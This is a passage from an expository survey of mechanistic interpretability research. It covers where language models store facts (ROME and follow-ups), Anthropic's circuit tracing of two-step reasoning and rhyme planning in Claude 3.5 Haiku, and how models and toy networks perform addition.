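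new W = W + (v* - W k*) uᵀ / (u · k*), where u = C⁻¹ k*

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*, because the u · k* terms cancel. For any other input k, the output changes in proportion to u · k. The matrix C describes which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and using it keeps changes to other stored associations small.

On 7,500 invented facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one almost every time with the original prompt and 96.4% of the time with reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the model rated the correct answer more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician". On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues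 took this as confirmation of the tracing results.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match holds for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was -0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

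ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average across all conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

This result is a reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that the edited layer stored the fact. A large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. If several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Paris", an edit that adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" will put "Rome" ahead without removing anything. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the editing method ROME inserts such a "loud" fact.

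This finding does not refute the three-step account. The evidence from attention knockout and from removing early MLP layers doesn't depend on editing, and Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where vectors carry factual information. They argue that where an edit will work best is a different question. Where the weights store a fact is slightly different from both, and may have no single answer.

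### Trying to read the look-up itself

The evidence so far indicates that early MLP layers enrich the subject, but it doesn't show how their neurons do it. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia-2.8B performs a narrow task, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, for 1,500 athletes.

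A model has to respond to the full name "Michael Jordan" to link it to basketball, because other people share each part of the name. Early attention heads bring the name's tokens together at "Jordan", and MLP layers 2 to 6 then produce a vector from which a simple linear calculation can extract the sport. The team's reduced model, which has only five MLP layers and takes the sum of the name's token vectors as input, gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

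The researchers could not explain how those five layers work. The look-up was spread across neurons and layers. Cutting the connections between the layers broke it, so the layers weren't simply repeating the same look-up in parallel. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses but found no meaningful intermediate steps.

The model may recall facts without intermediate steps that a person could name. A circuit for comparing years can use the order of the numbers, but knowing which sports other athletes play is little help in predicting which one Michael Jordan plays. If the task is almost pure memorisation, nothing in training would favour such steps. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a look-up table for names of several tokens, much like the embedding table for single tokens, and studying the vectors that come out. They could not rule out further structure inside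 those layers.

This case fits the look-up reading of the statistics claim better than the earlier ones, but the model doesn't look up a stored sentence. One change to one matrix altered the answers to many rewordings, so different sentences must draw on the same association. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and count internal links between a person and a sport as a form of understanding. That understanding would be limited, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues think this happens because the circuit runs only from subject to attribute. ROME has the same limit. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when it is asked which landmark Seattle is famous for.

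### What newer models have changed

The broad pattern also appears in newer models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two important sites in every language model it tested, an early one at the subject's tokens and a later one at the end of the prompt. In models that answer questions about images, only the later site was active. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B, which has gated neurons, and found that MLP layers 3 to 10 stood out most clearly from attention. ROME's formula still works with gating because the edit changes only the matrix that turns neuron activations into the layer's output.

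The Qwen models are a possible exception. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that restoring early attention outputs at the subject had an unusually large effect in these models, and that setting them to zero left fewer related words in the model's predictions. They concluded that Qwen stores many of its facts in attention layers. The test that freezes outputs at their noisy values gave a different result. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared when they froze the most important layers of each type:

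| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues argue that the freezing test underestimates attention's role, because information can bypass a frozen layer. But attention heads that only assemble the subject's name would produce the same results, since a model that can't combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" can't look up facts about the Eiffel Tower. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already explained a similar early attention effect in GPT-J this way. The experiments on Qwen show that early attention is necessary, but not that it stores the facts.

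Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the idea that a fact has a particular place at all. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they looked for sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers. In the skipped layers, they used vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers.

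Llama needed about five layers on average and Qwen about seven, mostly in the early part of the network. In Llama, 33% of these sets of layers skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second set that worked, usually longer and reaching deeper. In 44.5% of Llama's cases, the final enriched vector was not enough by itself, and later positions also needed information from the subject's vectors in earlier layers.

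Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that recall requires, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. However, they tested whole layers, so their results don't separate the role of attention from that of the MLPs. They also don't know whether the model uses the second set of layers in normal operation.

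In theory, either an MLP layer or attention heads can select the attribute that fits the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives one construction that uses an MLP layer for this and another that uses attention heads with no MLP layer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe how to construct MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, but say it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

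*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats enrichment, transfer of the relation and extraction as the accepted outline, with additive recall as a refinement. There is good evidence for the outline as a description of where information goes, but not for the claim that each fact sits in an identifiable layer. Choe, Hochman and their colleagues tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts layers.

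## Two-step answers and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A person completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might take the same two steps internally, without writing "Texas", or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

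In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for doing this and a series of case studies. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Haiku is far more capable than the models in most earlier circuit studies, but only Anthropic has access to its weights, so other researchers have had to test the findings on open models.

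### Replacing MLP layers with readable features

An ordinary transcoder approximates one MLP layer, using features that are easier to interpret than the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. For example:

estimated output of MLP layer 10 = sum over features in layers 1 to 10 of activation × the feature's output direction for layer 10

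Training minimises the error of these estimates plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which tokens it promotes.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. But the original model may build up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, and the simpler graph would hide this.

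If the transcoder replaces the MLP layers without correction, its errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer model, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's at each layer and position, and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and the scale factors of layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use different steps to get there.

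With attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature's input is proportional to its activation. This gives the arrows in the graph, called edges, a precise meaning:

edge weight = activation of the source feature × effect of one unit of it on the target feature's input

The effect of one unit of source activation depends on how well the source's output direction, after any attention heads have carried the output to the target's position, lines up with the target's input direction. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it, and the feature is active if this total exceeds a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 3.8, so the feature is active. If either of the first two edges were missing, it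 would be inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. The published diagrams, with a handful of labelled boxes, therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement. To test a diagram, researchers change the features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the diagram predicts.

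### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, which bypass the two-step route.

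Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting each group of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with a capital.

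Some of this agreement is automatic, because the way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees that certain effects on other features match the graph. It doesn't guarantee anything about the model's final answer, so they consider that answer the best evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the middle step. When the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, "California" features are active instead of "Texas" features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

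A stored sentence linking Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The later part of the circuit evidently finds the capital of whatever place the middle features represent. This is evidence against the simplest look-up explanation, in which the model retrieves whole sequences. But each of the two steps may still be a look-up, like recalling a single fact about the Eiffel Tower.

The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin", but the injected features overrode it, as a strong edit can override an original fact.

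### How often models chain facts

The Dallas graph covers one prompt in one model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that earlier graphs of multi-step answers in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, look similar to those in Claude. The two-step route is therefore not unique to Haiku or to large models.

Shortcuts may nevertheless account for many correct answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models frequently use direct associations between the first and last items in a chain. It cites a result where performance fell to nearly a third when researchers removed these shortcuts. The survey identifies genuine chaining by whether the model forms an internal representation of the middle item. Haiku's "Texas" features meet this condition, and the California swap shows that the model can use such a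 representation.

Even when a model combines two facts, it may not follow the order a diagram suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that each step has its own stage in the network, with the middle item found in earlier layers than the answer. It also examines cases where a model recalls each fact separately but gets the combined question wrong. One possible cause is that the middle item becomes available only after the layers that could have used it. Since factual recall relies heavily on early MLP layers, a model in which "Texas" appeared only in a late layer would have few layers left to retrieve its capital.

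### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To write a rhyming line, Haiku has to produce several words before it reaches the one that must rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line before selecting a word that both rhymed and fitted.

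These features received input from features on the word "it" that represented rhyming sounds. They promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line and also affected the words in between. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, with no comparison.

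In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, one token at a time. This changed the prediction for the last word only when they did it at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote a line ending in "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line ended in "the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

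The 70% figure measures how often an artificially activated feature can control the end of a line, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. The plans they found were also modest, consisting of one or two candidate words held for a single line, in a form of verse that makes it easy to predict where the rhyme will fall. Still, the features affected both the final word and the words leading up to it. Finding that the final word was predictable from the model's activations would not have been enough to show this.

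### Looking for planned rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen define planning as having an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" might already be present at "Texas" and later lead the model to produce "Austin". But the model doesn't need that representation to predict "is", so this would not be backward planning.

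They first tested this over a distance of one word. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" comes next. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The graphs contained "accountant" features that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in models that had failed to choose it. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

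Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in rhyming couplets. The larger Qwen models wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, "near end of line" features caused attention heads to copy sound features from the end of the first line, such as features for words that rhyme with "-ayed" when that line ended in "stayed". Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line made the larger models rhyme with the new sound in about 40% of cases. But the new line didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models planned forward, in the sense that an early representation caused a later word, but they showed little sign of backward planning.

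Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They avoided transcoders and calculated a steering vector from average activations:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average over lines with the new rhyme - average over lines with the old rhyme)

They then added this vector to the residual stream at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

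Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because that word determines the rhyme whether the model chooses its own rhyming word early or late. The words in the middle of the second line are more informative, so Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the steered rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

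The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is probably partly due to differences between the tests. In their main comparison, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word. Strong steering could produce the new rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of information about the rhyme, so their test could detect smaller contributions. Their result is good evidence that the second line often makes the coming rhyme more likely, but it is not good evidence that the model had chosen a particular word before starting the line.

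#### Whether the newline holds the plan

In Haiku, the important position was the newline. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching to test a wider range of model sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors for one token from the source run into the other run. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the source run's word when they patched every layer at once.

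| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is very large. Ma and Rui also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the rhyming word from the model's activations. Probes at the newline did well in the largest model of each family, including the Qwen and Llama models where patching the newline had almost no effect. Those models had information about the rhyme at the newline but didn't depend on it. For the same reason, a "rabbit" feature on the newline in Haiku would be weak evidence of planning without the interventions.

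In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. When they changed only what these heads copied from that word, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole vector at the best single layer. Patching the MLP layers at the newline had no effect.

Maar and colleagues studied how Gemma2 9B uses the rhyme to predict words. Two attention heads attended to the last word of the first line and to the newline, and brought the rhyme to the position where the model was writing. In four example couplets, setting these two heads' outputs to the values they would have under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turned the rhyme into predictions of particular words.

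Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, came closest to repeating the newline experiment on Haiku, using public cross-layer transcoders for four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the newline had a strong but short-lived effect. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases. In a typical result, injecting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended with the original rhyme.

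Jacopin may have tested the wrong features, having chosen them by the words they promote rather than by tracing them from a completed poem. In a further test on the same Gemma model, which didn't rely on features, Jacopin replaced the newline's vector at every layer with the one from a poem whose previous line had a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was changed. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Haiku result applies but doesn't refute it, because the models tested are much smaller.

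Size cannot be the only factor, however, because Gemma2 9B uses the newline and Llama-3.1 70B apparently does not. Nobody has yet explained why only some models use it. A model can also rhyme well without storing anything at the newline, because its attention heads can attend directly to the earlier rhyming word.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. These cases are good evidence that a mechanism exists in Haiku but poor evidence of how common it is.

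Error terms are one reason for failure. They have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced back any further, and nobody can interpret what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

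The graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer may depend on one feature switching another off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the suppressed features exist and add them to the graph.

Long chains of edges are less reliable than single edges. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected version with transcoder features, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. In their case studies, they usually tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest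 effect. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the general role of a group of features than for the exact weights in the graph.

Researchers can check the method by applying it where much of the circuit is already known. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire found features that are active before larger numbers or later dates, including one that responded to a date in Roman numerals. But these features split up the comparison between years differently from the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described in 2023. One of the most influential features favoured late years whatever the start year was, so it could promote "62" even after a start year of 90. Another was active only for start years from about 6 to 14. The method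 found features relevant to the task, but explaining the whole comparison would require combining features from many start years. Some researchers avoid training a substitute by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons.

### Explaining where attention heads look

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they can show what a head carried from one token to another but not why it attended to that token. Sometimes this omits the whole mechanism, as when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an induction head attended to that token because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

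Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial solution in July of that year. If each position's vector is a sum of features, the dot product of query and key splits into one term for every pair of features:

attention score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i × b_j × (W_Q v_i · W_K u_j)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current position and v_i is its direction, while b_j and u_j are the same quantities for feature j at the earlier position. The full formula also has terms for errors and constants. The largest terms show which combinations of features led the head to attend to the earlier position. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to every edge in the graph, to find out which heads to examine.

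Information can pass through several heads on its way from one transcoder feature to another, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders, networks that break the residual stream into features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so it cannot involve a chain of heads. However, this approach loses the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders provide, so an edge through an MLP layer may hold only for the prompt being studied.

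On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found the two steps of an induction circuit, but the heads relied more on meaning than in the textbook version. First, heads at "Sally" attended to a title before a name and copied information from "Aunt". Later heads, at the second "Aunt", attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when only a few stopped attending, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

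The method also helped with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 was option B. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt. The new analysis found heads that attend to options with active "correct answer" features, especially when the prompt calls for a choice. Experiments that weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C supported this explanation.

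Kamath and colleagues found a limited set of heads that connect "small" features to "large" ones on the French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is". These heads attend to "small" partly because of a group of "opposite" features at the end of the prompt. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made Haiku give French words close in meaning to "small" instead.

Each of these explanations covers the score of only one position. Softmax weighs each position's score against the others, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other token has a low score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the other positions' scores, but they still have to search by hand for the features that kept those scores low. They also left the effect of word order for later work. If a prompt mentioned both an Aunt Sally and an Aunt Mary, the features they describe would not explain why the model would pick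 the more recent name.

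## Adding two numbers

To complete "36 + 59 =", a language model must produce a number that isn't in the prompt. It could have memorised the answer, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, or it could have learned a method that works for any pair. Researchers agree on which parts of the model perform the addition, but have given competing explanations of how those parts compute 95.

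Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to locate the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic, using bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =". The first MLP layer processes each number and the operator at its own position. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers turn it into an answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found much the same arrangement in GPT-J, where patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has a similar layout.

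These models read every number up to a few hundred as a single token, so they would have to recover the digits, such as the 3 and the 6 in "36", before they could add column by column. Gemma 2 9B instead reads each digit as a separate token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine the digits.

### Many rough rules at once

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons in the middle and late MLP layers and found that few of them mattered. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations and stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%. They plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =", it therefore promotes the right answer,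 158, along with nearby numbers. Other neurons respond, for example, to an even first number or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". No rule identifies the answer alone, but the rules overlap at the right number. With invented contributions to the logits, 36 + 59 might go like this:

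| Neuron's rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 88 and 102 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

To count the neurons that fit this description, the researchers wrote a program that compares the prompts on which a neuron is most active with the prompts that a rule covers. The program counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. That figure slightly overstates the fit, because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons and allowed a match to have many exceptions. They acknowledge that people tend to find the patterns they can name.

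Their ablations are better evidence. When they removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the calculations that rule covers, and by less on others. The loss was partial because each calculation draws on several types of rule. They also used only the numbers in each prompt to work out which rules applied, then removed neurons for those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

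The prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. In the failures, the matching neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

Pythia-6.9B develops these neurons gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. At every checkpoint, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. They conclude that the models use something between a robust algorithm and a memorised table of answers.

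The rules apply across notations. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that were important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They infer that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. However, these late neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations may simply supply the correct answer, regardless of what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

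### Adding by rotation in a toy model

The rival account began with much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number can be represented as an angle on the clock, and adding two numbers means adding their angles.

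The network does this on several circles at once. For a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is a rotation by w = 2πk / 113. The embedding table turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, and the attention and MLP layers combine these using the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) - sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

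The output weights then score each candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

logit of c ≈ sum over circles of (strength of the circle × cos(w(a + b - c)))

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a single circle isn't enough because numbers near the answer on that circle score almost as high. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, since 8 steps go almost all the way around the circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores -0.99. Only the right answer scores high at all five frequencies, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

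Nanda and colleagues could check this account unusually thoroughly. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a wave of a single frequency explained at least 85% of the neuron's variation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so they contributed only noise to the task. When the researchers deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the network did worse than random guessing.

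*Assign and Add* (2026) examined a small transformer that solves modular addition problems with variables. The same MLP layer does the addition whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or assigns them to letters first. Attention fetches the right values, and the neurons again show Fourier features.

### From memorising to generalising

The toy network is also the best-studied case of grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later, and rather suddenly. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

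Knowing the circuit let the researchers see what happened before the jump. At each stage of training, they removed the five key frequencies from the network's output and measured the effect on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and did not rely on these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the rotation method even for pairs it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed during this period because the memorised answers still interfered. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

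The change depends on weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero. The rotation circuit adds the numbers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The network never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure, and it generalised without delay when trained on a larger share of the pairs. These conditions differ greatly from those of a language model, which is trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

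### The Pizza alternative

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the rotation method, which they named the Clock. A transformer with fixed attention weights learned a different method, which they named the Pizza, that averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

A clock face shows how it works. The pairs 10 and 2, 11 and 1, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and their midpoints lie on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, such as 11 and 3 or 8 and 6, have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7. The network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right slice of the pizza. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 12 and 6 have the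 same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8.

The two methods predict different logits, up to a constant factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a - b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula falls to zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle but 91.4% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

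In the Clock, the network must multiply a quantity from a by one from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Many ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

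*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that one-layer MLP networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers use far fewer. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with. The methods may still have more in common than these differences suggest. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the Pizza's flat discs as a projection of a doughnut-shaped surface, and argues that networks trained on this task tend towards the same geometry in their outputs.

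Tiny networks trained on the same sums can use either method, so researchers who find numbers arranged in a circle inside a larger language model can't tell from that alone how the model adds them.

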